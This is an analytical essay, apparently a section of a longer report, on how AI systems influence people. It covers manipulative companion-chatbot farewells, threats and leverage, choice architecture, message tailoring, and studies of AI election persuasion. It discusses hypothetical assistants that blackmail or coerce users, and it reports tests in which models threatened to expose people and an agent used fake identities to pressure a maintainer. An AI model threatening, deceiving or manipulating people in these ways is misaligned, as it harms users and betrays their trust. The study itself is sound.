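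Hinting at one more thing to say kept people longest and caused no detectable resentment, so a company that removed only the replies users complained about would keep this one. It's also the hardest tactic to judge by the fittingness test. If Jessie has something worth hearing, the user's curiosity is appropriate, and a human friend might say the same thing to someone who was leaving. If Jessie has nothing to add and says it only to delay the user, the curiosity rests on a false belief. Pleading is easier to judge, because guilt would be appropriate only if leaving harmed Jessie, a program the researchers built for the experiment.

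When asked, people rated all five tactics, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) added that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity.

The experiments can't show how people respond to a companion they have known for a year. Someone attached to it might feel guilty about leaving, or might enjoy being missed. The hint had no more effect after 15 minutes of conversation than after five, but neither is long enough to form much of a bond.

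### Staying without being persuaded

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt after Jessie's reply. Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain why people stayed, but curiosity did when Jessie hinted at having more to say. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which suggests short bursts of protest. Participants rated their feelings after the conversation had ended, so continuing to talk may have affected their ratings.

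Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative farewell, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% were polite, some of them reassuring Jessie or offering to come back later, as they might with a person. Others pushed back, and one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

These people kept talking, but nothing suggests that they came to believe anything new. Users can reply without accepting what the chatbot said. An angry user may write back to say it's wrong, and a curious one may leave as soon as she gets her answer.

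The same difference could explain why appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion in the DeepMind study. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman who opposes facial recognition that she will be to blame if the police can't find a missing child. She might send three more angry messages defending herself, which would count as engagement, but leave more opposed than before.

A longer conversation might give a chatbot more opportunities to persuade. Researchers could test this by having the chatbot Jessie promote a paid subscription after the goodbye and comparing how many people buy it with and without the manipulative farewell. But an app that shows advertisements can profit from the extra time without persuading the user of anything, even if the user spends that time arguing.

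## Leverage: offers, threats and the arrangement of choices

Leverage is influence through control over what a person stands to gain or lose. Like the companion chatbot that people stayed to argue with, it can change what people do without changing their minds.

Suppose Lena uses an AI assistant that keeps her diary and notes. The company behind it sells a premium plan for £10 a month, but she thinks the plan is worth only £7. The assistant could try to convince her that it is worth more, perhaps by pointing out a feature she has overlooked. Or it could offer her the plan for £5, which she could accept while still thinking it is worth £7.

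She does have to believe that the company will charge her only £5. Leverage therefore depends on a belief about what the other party will do, but it can work without changing her opinion of the plan. A study that asked her to rate the plan from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation would then find no effect, even though she bought it.

### Offers, threats and baselines

Offers and threats both take the form "I will do this if you do that, and otherwise I won't." In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

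A proposal is a threat if the outcome the person likes less is worse for them than the baseline, meaning how things would stand without the proposal. If that outcome is no worse than the baseline, the proposal is an offer. A woman who refuses a robber's demand keeps her money, but he hurts her. Normally she would keep her money unhurt, so he has made a threat. A customer who turns down a package holiday keeps her money and has no holiday, just as before, so the travel agent has made an offer.

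Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes a statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, from a moral baseline, which is what ought to happen. The two usually agree, but they differ in an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the slave is entitled not to be beaten at all.

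Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted preferences to decide every case, but then a customer who would prefer free electricity could claim she was being coerced whenever the supplier threatened to cut her off for not paying. Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether refusing would leave the person worse off than she ought to be. This test handles both the slave case and the electricity case, though people often disagree about what someone is owed.

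A threat can also be too weak to coerce, since coercion has to leave the person with "no acceptable alternative", a condition Harrison (2015) quotes from Allen Wood in a review of *Manipulation*. If the assistant threatened to delete Lena's list of favourite songs, it would wrong her, but she could refuse and start a new list.

Wood defines coercion only by the victim's options, so the definition can be applied to a computer program without deciding whether the program can intend anything. The drawback is that it allows coercion without a coercer. A person trapped under a fallen tree would count as coerced, though most people would say the person was just stuck.

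### A discount, a withdrawal and a secret

The assistant tells Lena that she can have a year of the premium plan for £90 instead of £120. If she declines, the price is still £120, so this is an offer on either baseline. The saving is a reason to buy, and she can weigh it against the £90.

Some philosophers think even offers can coerce. In David Zimmerman's example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance, while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. The work is better than starving, but Zimmerman compares it with what the person could have had without the employer's interference. Similarly, if the company stopped Lena from exporting her notes and then offered her a discount to stay, the fair comparison would be with being free to take her notes elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any coercion here lies in trapping the person,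 and that the offer itself may be exploitation.

A warning that a service will end is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant writes, "Your card has expired. We'll close your account on Friday unless you update it." Nobody owes Lena a service she doesn't pay for, so this resembles the electricity bill. But suppose she has paid until December, and the assistant says it will close her account on Friday unless she lets the company read her contacts. This is a threat, because refusing would leave her worse off than she is entitled to be. She has an acceptable alternative if she can move her notes to another service in ten minutes, but she may not have one if the account holds the only record of her medication and she can't copy it by Friday.

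The wording alone can't settle such cases. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines an investigator who won't look into a jewel theft unless the owner pays $1,000. A private detective may make this demand, but a police officer may not, because the police already owe the owner an investigation. Similarly, someone judging the assistant's warning from a transcript would also need to see Lena's contract.

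The size of the threatened loss doesn't determine whether a threat is permissible either. In another of White's examples, a supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports on time, but may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if the employee would much rather lose his tyres than his job.

Finally, suppose Lena's diary mentions an interview with a rival firm, and the assistant threatens to tell her manager unless she renews. Telling the manager would break a confidence the company owes her, so this is clearly a threat. A neighbour who happened to see her at the interview owes her no such confidence. He may be free to mention it to her manager, yet if he demands £500 to keep quiet, he is blackmailing her. The baseline test doesn't easily explain why, because telling the manager wouldn't leave her worse off than she is entitled to be.

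In one answer that Kiener describes, the blackmailer ties a permissible act to a demand that has no proper connection with it. White argues that wrongful threats impose a responsibility on the victim that she shouldn't have to bear. Lena, for example, would have to pay to control what her neighbour says, although his behaviour is his own responsibility. *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) starts from a presumption against threats in general but accepts that many are justified.

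### False promises, bluffs and threats to leave

Leverage depends on what the target expects, so a system can use it without being able to carry out its offers or threats. If Lena renews today because the assistant promised her a £20 refund for doing so, and the company never pays it, she has acted on a false belief about what she would gain. The offer breaks Anthropic's rule that appeals to self-interest must be accurate and relevant, though it would comply if the refund were real.

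A bluff is the corresponding deception with a threat. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, compares it with a false warning. The assistant would give a false warning if it lied to Lena that hackers will delete her notes if she cancels, and it would bluff if it lied that it will delete them itself. Either lie might stop her cancelling. Anderson thinks the bluff also wrongs her by using the threatener's power over her. He likens the difference to that between fraud and robbery.

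He also lists conditions that make a threat credible. The threatener must seem able to carry it out, the target must have no easy way to prevent it, and there must be some reason to think that complying will help. A chatbot that can only write text usually fails the first condition. An assistant with access to a person's files and email may meet it, although a threat also warns that person to change their password and copy their files. Giving an assistant more access could therefore increase its leverage without making it better at arguing.

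A companion app can combine leverage, emotion and deception in a single message. Suppose a companion tells Daniel that it will stop talking to him if he goes on a date. The threat is leverage because the companion controls something Daniel wants, and it works through emotion because he wants it only out of attachment to the companion. The threat is also deceptive if the app would keep answering him for as long as he paid.

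It is less clear whether such a threat is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves emotional manipulation out of its narrower sense of coercion. White gives an example closer to Daniel's, in which a man says he will destroy the only copy of his book unless a woman goes out with him. The book is his to destroy, but he wrongly makes her responsible for saving it.

### Arranging the options

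A company can also influence a choice by changing how the options appear, with little change to what each one offers. This is related to leverage because the company controls the options, but it can do this without rewarding or punishing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nudges, the best-known kind of arrangement, as subtle influences that don't coerce. A possible exception is the mirrors that researchers put in shopping trolleys to make shoppers think about their weight. Kiener cites an argument that these could become coercive by shaming obese customers.

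A default is what happens if a person doesn't choose. Suppose 100 customers see a box for automatic renewal. Thirty want it, 20 don't, and 50 leave the box as they find it. If the box starts empty, 30 customers renew automatically, but if it starts ticked, 80 do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes earlier studies in which defaults had this kind of effect on organ donation and green energy use.

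An anchor is a starting point, often a number, that pulls later judgements towards it. Lena might offer £200 for a second-hand bicycle if nobody suggested a price, but £260 if the assistant first mentioned one that sold for £400. The higher offer would be reasonable if the £400 bicycle was similar, but a mistake if it was a racing model. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example without numbers, in which a user asks a model for the most important political questions and then thinks mainly about the topics in its answer.

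A decoy is an extra option that makes another one look better. Suppose a company sells 100 gigabytes of storage for £5 and 300 for £10, and 40 of 100 customers choose the larger plan. The company then adds a plan with 200 gigabytes for £10. Nobody should want this plan, but it makes 300 gigabytes for the same price look generous, and 55 of 100 customers might now choose the 300-gigabyte plan.

A reference point is the position from which a person counts gains and losses. People offered a choice between a certain £50 and a coin toss for £100 or nothing tend to take the £50. If they are first given £100 and must then choose between losing £50 and a coin toss to lose all of it or none, they tend to gamble. In both cases, the choice is between finishing with £50 and having an even chance of finishing with £100 or nothing.

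The choice of reference point can also make an offer look like a threat, or a threat look like an offer. A company that charges £90 a year to customers who pay yearly and £120 a year to those who pay monthly can call the difference a £30 discount or a £30 surcharge. Customers are entitled to the same thing in both cases, so calling it a surcharge doesn't turn the offer into a threat, though it may feel like one.

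### Tests of arranged choices with AI

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues tested the arrangement of choices directly on people. Listing the sponsored books first had little effect, but position is only one kind of arrangement, and a pre-ticked box might have had a larger effect.

Other researchers have tested how the arrangement of options affects the models' own choices. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) bases the finding in its title on a game in which models chose between baskets of prizes. They could spend points to look inside or accept a default basket. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), pre-filling a value changed what models chose in two social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict. The wording of the default mattered more than which model was choosing.

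These results matter to anyone who lets an AI agent choose for them, although they don't measure influence on people. If Lena sends an agent to buy travel insurance and the seller's website preselects the most expensive cover, that default could affect the agent's choice without her seeing the page.

Simulated people are also a poor substitute for real ones in this kind of test. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compared human participants with "digital twins", language models that stand in for particular people. A decoy shifted the humans' choices but not the twins', and the twins predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices correctly. A company that tested a decoy only on simulated customers could wrongly conclude that it would not affect real ones.

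### Threats by AI systems

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues described the coercive capabilities of AI systems as "largely hypothetical". In 2025, Anthropic reported that models in constructed tests had threatened to expose people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) described one of the institute's tests, in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused its request.

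A model can make a threat that nobody yields to, and Kiener notes that most theorists wouldn't call an unsuccessful threat coercion. The pressure on the maintainer was closer to deception than to leverage, since it relied on fake identities. AISI had switched off some safeguards and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

There is little evidence on how people respond to threats from an AI system. Participants in Muir and colleagues' survey imagined threats from another person, and the people whom the companion Jessie begged to stay had little to lose by leaving.

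## Tailoring a message to what a person believes or values

A persuader who knows or has inferred something about a person can tailor an argument, offer or emotional appeal to them. When a political campaign does this, researchers often call it microtargeting.

### A belief, a value or a weakness

Suppose a town plans to lower its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles an hour. Grace opposes the plan, and a campaign uses a chatbot to try to change her mind.

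The chatbot could tailor its message to one of Grace's beliefs. She has said that the limit would make her late for work, so the chatbot could point out that only one mile of her drive is inside the zone, and that driving a mile at 20 miles an hour takes three minutes instead of two.

The chatbot could appeal to a person's values. Grace thinks parents do too much for their children, so it could tell her that slower traffic would let more children walk to school alone. To someone who cares more about fairness, it might say that people without cars bear much of the danger from drivers. Psychologists call this moral reframing, which means presenting the same proposal as serving whatever the listener already cares about.

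The chatbot could instead target a trait, such as a tendency to worry. It has information that Grace loses sleep over accidents, so late one evening it tells her to picture her son lying in the road.

Answering her objection about the commute respects her reasoning, because it addresses a concern she actually has and she can check the answer on a map. Appealing to children's independence does too, provided the limit would actually increase it. If there is no school in the zone, the chatbot has appealed to a value that the plan doesn't serve. The message about her son gives no information about how likely an accident is or how far the limit would reduce the risk. It works by making it harder for her to keep the danger in proportion.

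Tailoring a message to a trait isn't always exploitation. A good doctor speaks more gently to an anxious patient. A travel company that tells outgoing people about the nightlife in Rome is giving them a relevant reason to go, because the trait is a clue to what they would enjoy.

### Telling each person a different half of the truth

El-Sayed and colleagues worry about messages like the one about Grace's son, in which tailoring strengthens another form of manipulation. They see "little inherent process harm" in tailoring itself, which they call personalisation, and rank it as the least risky of their six mechanisms. They suggest that a persuader can have a responsibility to tailor rational arguments. For example, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to her. They also don't count it as rational persuasion when a persuader uses technical language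 that the listener can't follow.

In a harder case, the speed limit would have two drawbacks. The council would pay for the new signs by charging for the car park that Grace uses, and her neighbour Amir would miss his train because his bus would run late. The chatbot tells Grace about the bus and Amir about the car park. Each message is accurate and looks balanced because it mentions a drawback, but it leaves out the one most likely to change that person's mind.

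A single leaflet that mentioned both drawbacks couldn't do this, because Grace and Amir would each find the one that affected them. Tailoring does more here than strengthen another trick, because each message misleads only if it reaches the right person.

El-Sayed and colleagues could reply that the fault is the omission, which they classify separately as cherry-picking. That preserves their claim about tailoring, but it doesn't help a reviewer who reads only Grace's message and finds nothing wrong with it. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to compare her message with Amir's and know how Grace and Amir each travel. Matz, Teeny and colleagues warn in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) that auditors will find it nearly impossible to reconstruct what each person saw.

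### Matching messages to personality and moral values

Matz and colleagues also provide some of the main evidence that tailoring works. In seven experiments with 1,788 people, they had early OpenAI models write messages from very short instructions, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". In most of the experiments, they tested whether people preferred messages written for their own psychological profile over messages written for other profiles. Of 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked most consistently for extraversion and openness to experience. The researchers left out neuroticism, the tendency to worry, so their results don't cover messages that frighten anxious people.

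One experiment tested moral reframing by having ChatGPT write five speeches in favour of climate action, each appealing to a different moral concern. The loyalty speech was about protecting one's community and country, while the fairness speech was about the harm to people with low incomes. Participants divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but there was no clear pattern for care or purity. The effects were modest. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness gave the fairness speech about a quarter of a standard deviation more points.

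The points show which speech people preferred, but not whether it changed their views on climate change. The other experiments also relied on ratings or on how much people said they would pay or donate. When people prefer a matching advertisement to a mismatched one, it may be because the mismatched one put them off.

Only the last experiment compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement based on their most unusual trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who first saw a generic one. They also said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For Nike trainers, neither difference was statistically significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip is easier to tailor because it can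 offer different activities to different people.

In another of the experiments, telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities did not detectably change the matching effect. We would expect this if the advertisements worked by describing things people would enjoy, because people can still want those things after learning how the advertiser chose them.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested whether AI could serve as a "manipulation machine" that infers people's personalities from what they read and writes political advertisements to suit their vulnerabilities. People found advertisements matched to their personality more persuasive, but Rogiers and colleagues describe the effects as small.

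### What the 64% measures

The most quoted figure on tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent was told the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

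The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. The figures show how much higher or lower the odds were that participants would agree more with their opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

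Salvi and colleagues restate the first row by saying that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, "given that they were not equally persuasive". This means that if someone who debated GPT-4 and someone who debated a human started with the same opinion but finished with different ratings, there is about a 64% chance that the person who debated GPT-4 finished closer to the opponent's side. If GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive, the chance would be 50%. The 64.4% figure comes from the odds ratio of 1.812, since 1.812 divided by 2.812 is 0.644.

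The 64.4% covers only pairs that didn't tie, and ties are likely on a five-point scale. If 40 of 100 pairs tied, GPT-4 would come out ahead in about 39 and the human in about 21. The figure is therefore not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded, and it doesn't mean GPT-4 was 64% more persuasive. GPT-4's advantage was about 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Scimex's press notice, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, gives the 64% without mentioning that it excludes ties, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls it a "success rate".

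The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because it compares an AI that had personal data with a human who didn't. A more relevant comparison is GPT-4 with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) put the increase in odds at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are compatible with either no benefit from tailoring or a large one. The researchers now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage to tailoring alone.

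The debate format makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. Participants defended an assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to become more attached to it. The human opponents had only a few minutes to work out how to use the personal data. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the data, so the researchers suspect that any benefit from the data came from which issues GPT-4 raised.

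### Political messages with and without tailoring

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested tailoring more directly. They randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to read either one 200-word message by GPT-4 or nothing. Some messages were generic, some were tailored to between one and nine facts about the reader, such as their age, religion, occupation or party, and some were tailored to false facts about the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for its position.

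| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did no better than generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Tailoring a message to nine facts about a person was no more effective than tailoring it to one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everybody. GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what particular groups believe. Or it may be accurate about a group's typical opinion but treat every member as typical, which can produce stereotyped messages that put people off.

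The result applies to one model and one way of instructing it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that it doesn't rule out effective tailoring by AI, and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

The next large experiments, reported by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, covered immigration, with 1,862 people, and schools, with 1,819. GPT-4 wrote either a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background and views, or replies in a six-turn conversation. Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages had no clear advantage over generic ones. The experiments could have detected a difference of about two points, but not a much smaller one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, using personal details added only 0.4 points.

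Research from 2026 hasn't settled whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worst in both. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues on flood barriers, mentioning a person's job or hobbies made the assistant less persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence on tailoring as mixed. Pooling the studies would not have helped much, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study in its review that explicitly used tailoring.

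### Why the studies disagree

One reason for the conflict is that, as Yazan and colleagues point out, some researchers tailored their messages to people's stated preferences and others to demographic data. A chatbot can infer very little about why Grace opposes a speed limit from the fact that she is a 45-year-old woman with a degree, but if it knows she is worried about being late, it can address that worry directly.

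Costello and colleagues' dialogues about conspiracy theories adapted to each person's belief and, according to Rogiers and colleagues, reduced belief by about 20%. That figure is the effect of the whole conversation, including its facts, so it doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed.

The measured effect of tailoring also depends on what counts as "untailored". In a conversation, a model adapts to what the person writes even if it has no personal data. When Grace complains about her commute, an untailored chatbot can reply about her commute. Telling it her age and party may then make little difference, even if responding to her objection makes a large one. GPT-4 read its opponents' arguments in every debate that Salvi and colleagues ran. Even the generic messages in Argyle and colleagues' experiments were partly tailored, because the researchers first asked people for their opinions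 and generally had GPT-4 argue against those opinions.

The writer of a single message has to guess how to use background information about the reader and can't respond to objections. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that tailoring might have a larger advantage in conversation, where a model can respond over several turns. Argyle and colleagues' results don't support this, since their model also had personal data in conversation and still did no better than one generic message. Those conversations were short, however, and longer ones might give different results.

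The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues found clearer effects on how persuasive people thought a message was than on how much they said they would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* describes similar results from charity experiments, in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

The experiments give little reason to think that giving a model a list of demographic facts about someone makes it much more persuasive about politics. They provide less evidence about whether answering the person's own reasons does, because few compared a model that did this with one that couldn't.

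### What a model can work out about a person

In most of these experiments, people filled in a questionnaire about themselves, but outside an experiment, a chatbot's operator might have to infer the same details. Salvi and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, status updates, and posts on Reddit and Twitter. Matz and colleagues add credit card spending and phone sensor data. They note that algorithms predict openness and extraversion from Facebook updates more accurately than conscientiousness or agreeableness. Their tailored messages also worked best for openness and extraversion.

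It is less clear how accurately a model could infer such traits from ordinary chats. A social media profile may contain years of posts about someone's life, whereas many people ask a chatbot mainly about recipes or spreadsheets. But some users tell a chatbot things they would never post, such as that they can't sleep or are afraid of losing their job, so the chatbot doesn't have to infer those weaknesses.

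A wrong guess about a person can make a tailored message less persuasive than a generic one, by about three points in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. If a correct guess added one point and a wrong guess subtracted three, the model would have to guess correctly more than three times out of four for tailoring to help. A chatbot can often avoid this risk by asking people what they think. Once Grace has explained that she is worried about her commute, it can respond to that worry without knowing anything about her personality.

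## Whether the effects appear and last outside experiments

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and measured their opinions a few minutes later. Outside an experiment, nobody pays voters to read what a chatbot writes, and a change of opinion affects their votes only if it lasts until election day.

### Three elections

Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues came closer to ordinary politics in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025). They recruited thousands of people online before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each person talked with a model randomly assigned to support one of the leading candidates. David Rand, a senior author, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the conversations lasted about six minutes on average.

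In the United States, models arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to an AFP report in Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper. In Canada and Poland, models moved supporters of the other side by up to ten points. When the researchers asked how people would vote if the election took place that day, about one in 25 Americans switched, as did roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles.

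A four-point shift changes few votes because most people aren't near the middle of the scale. Americans may have moved less because they already knew a lot about Trump and Harris.

Rand told Marketplace that the effects were perhaps three to four times as large as those of a standard political advertisement. Models instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive. Models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

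Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. The experiments could understate the effects, because the warning may have put people on their guard, or overstate them, because payment kept people reading arguments they might have abandoned at home. Rand himself notes that stating a voting intention is not the same as voting.

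### What remains after a month

Press reports often merge this study with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which appeared in Science on the same day. In Vanguard, Rand says that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the United States and about half in Britain. The American figure comes from Lin and colleagues, and the British one from Hackenburg and colleagues, who studied policy opinions and recruited only in Britain.

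A third of almost four points is a little over one point. The British effect may have lasted better because people hear less about a typical policy than about a presidential candidate, so fewer later messages compete with the conversation. But the two studies also differed in country, model and conversation length.

Some effects last longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research on AI risks, lists the 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 16.5 points and the effect was still there two months later. One of the experiment's conversations was about the theory that burning jet fuel couldn't have brought down the World Trade Center because it can't melt steel. The model explained that steel loses about half its strength long before it melts. Someone who remembers that can answer the theory the next time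 it comes up, whereas a voter choosing between two candidates has many other things to consider.

These follow-ups measured how much of the effect of one or a few conversations lasted. They don't show whether the effects of ten conversations over a campaign would accumulate, or whether the later ones would add little to the first.

### Why the average hides so much

The experiments with voters compared AI with no persuasion or with advertisements. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* compared AI with human persuaders, pooling 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were about as persuasive as the humans.

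The researchers measured the difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of people's answers and corrects for small samples. Their estimate was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a half-point advantage for AI, with an interval from about one point in favour of humans to about two in favour of AI.

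The individual results varied widely, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Neither the model, the topic nor the format (a single message or a conversation) clearly explained these differences on its own, but analyzed together, the three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

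This explanation is fragile. The combined analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and it implied that models of the GPT-3 generation were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that the analysis may overfit, meaning it may describe accidents in these results that wouldn't recur in new ones. The paper also counts five comparisons as conversations in one place and four in another, which matters when there are only 12. Some of the variation probably arises because the studies measured different things, from answers to a paid quiz to ratings of how convincing a vaccination message seemed.

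The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is weak evidence about the newer models that beat champion debaters. It is even weaker evidence about persuasion outside experiments, because all seven studies recruited people from paid online panels.

### Where is the influence?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would save a campaign between a quarter and a half of the cost, which is useful but much less than the near-zero cost of generating text might suggest.

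Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that success in experiments has not turned into influence in the world. His main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and lost badly.
- If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
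- One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them.

The first two points are weak evidence about chatbots because they concern advertisements, which can't reply. An election result also can't show what would have happened without the advertisements. If the ads won Republicans half a point in a year when everything else went against the party, a four-point polling error would hide the effect. The low reply rate is more relevant because it concerns the kind of conversation that researchers have tested.

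Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations are better evidence, since the operators wanted to influence people and their posts were public. But a company can report only operations that used its own models and that it caught, and the most successful ones may be among those it missed.

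### From a text message to a vote

For a campaign's chatbot to change an election, a voter has to encounter it, keep talking, hold on to the new opinion when the other side replies, remember it, and act on it. Experiments pay people to complete the first two steps. The table uses figures from different sources to estimate what would happen if a campaign texted a hypothetical million voters. It assumes that 1.7% reply, that 15% of those who reply have a substantial conversation, and that the American results of Lin and colleagues apply to them.

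| Stage | Share who continue | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Have a long conversation | 15% | 2,550 |
| Say they would switch their vote | 1 in 25 | 102 |
| Would still switch a month later | 1 in 3 | 34 |

The 15% is the middle of Tadepalli's range for people who stayed for an hour or more, far longer than anyone needs. If everybody who replied were as persuadable as the participants, the last figure would be about 230. Companies that sell the service are more optimistic. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), a partner at one such firm says 5% to 10% of people respond. He also says the firm had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one for every 100 texts, though some voters may have received several texts.

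A small effect can matter more than a large one if it reaches many more people. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which ordinary campaign texts, without chatbot conversations, raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in 2018, or 2,500 extra voters per million people.

People who already use a chatbot are easier to reach because they start the conversation, so no campaign has to win their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to help stop a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another challenger.

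Such users are still a minority. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. Even so, campaigns have begun trying to influence what chatbots tell these users. According to Marketplace, chatbots didn't recognise one race for a transit board near Denver, so a candidate in the race got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site.

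Most experiments leave out the third step, hearing the other side. A participant hears a model argue for Harris and then rates the candidates, but at home she might see a Trump advertisement an hour later. If both campaigns have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, much of the effect could cancel out. It wouldn't cancel if the campaigns reached different voters or only one had a chatbot.

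The last step is getting people to act, and the evidence for this mostly involves small commitments. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that the experiment in which a model raised more for charity than professional canvassers involved only fractions of a pound. People may be more careful with larger sums.

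### How much the silence proves

A common reply to the sceptics is that private conversations leave few traces. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that watchdogs can't track messages that only one person sees.

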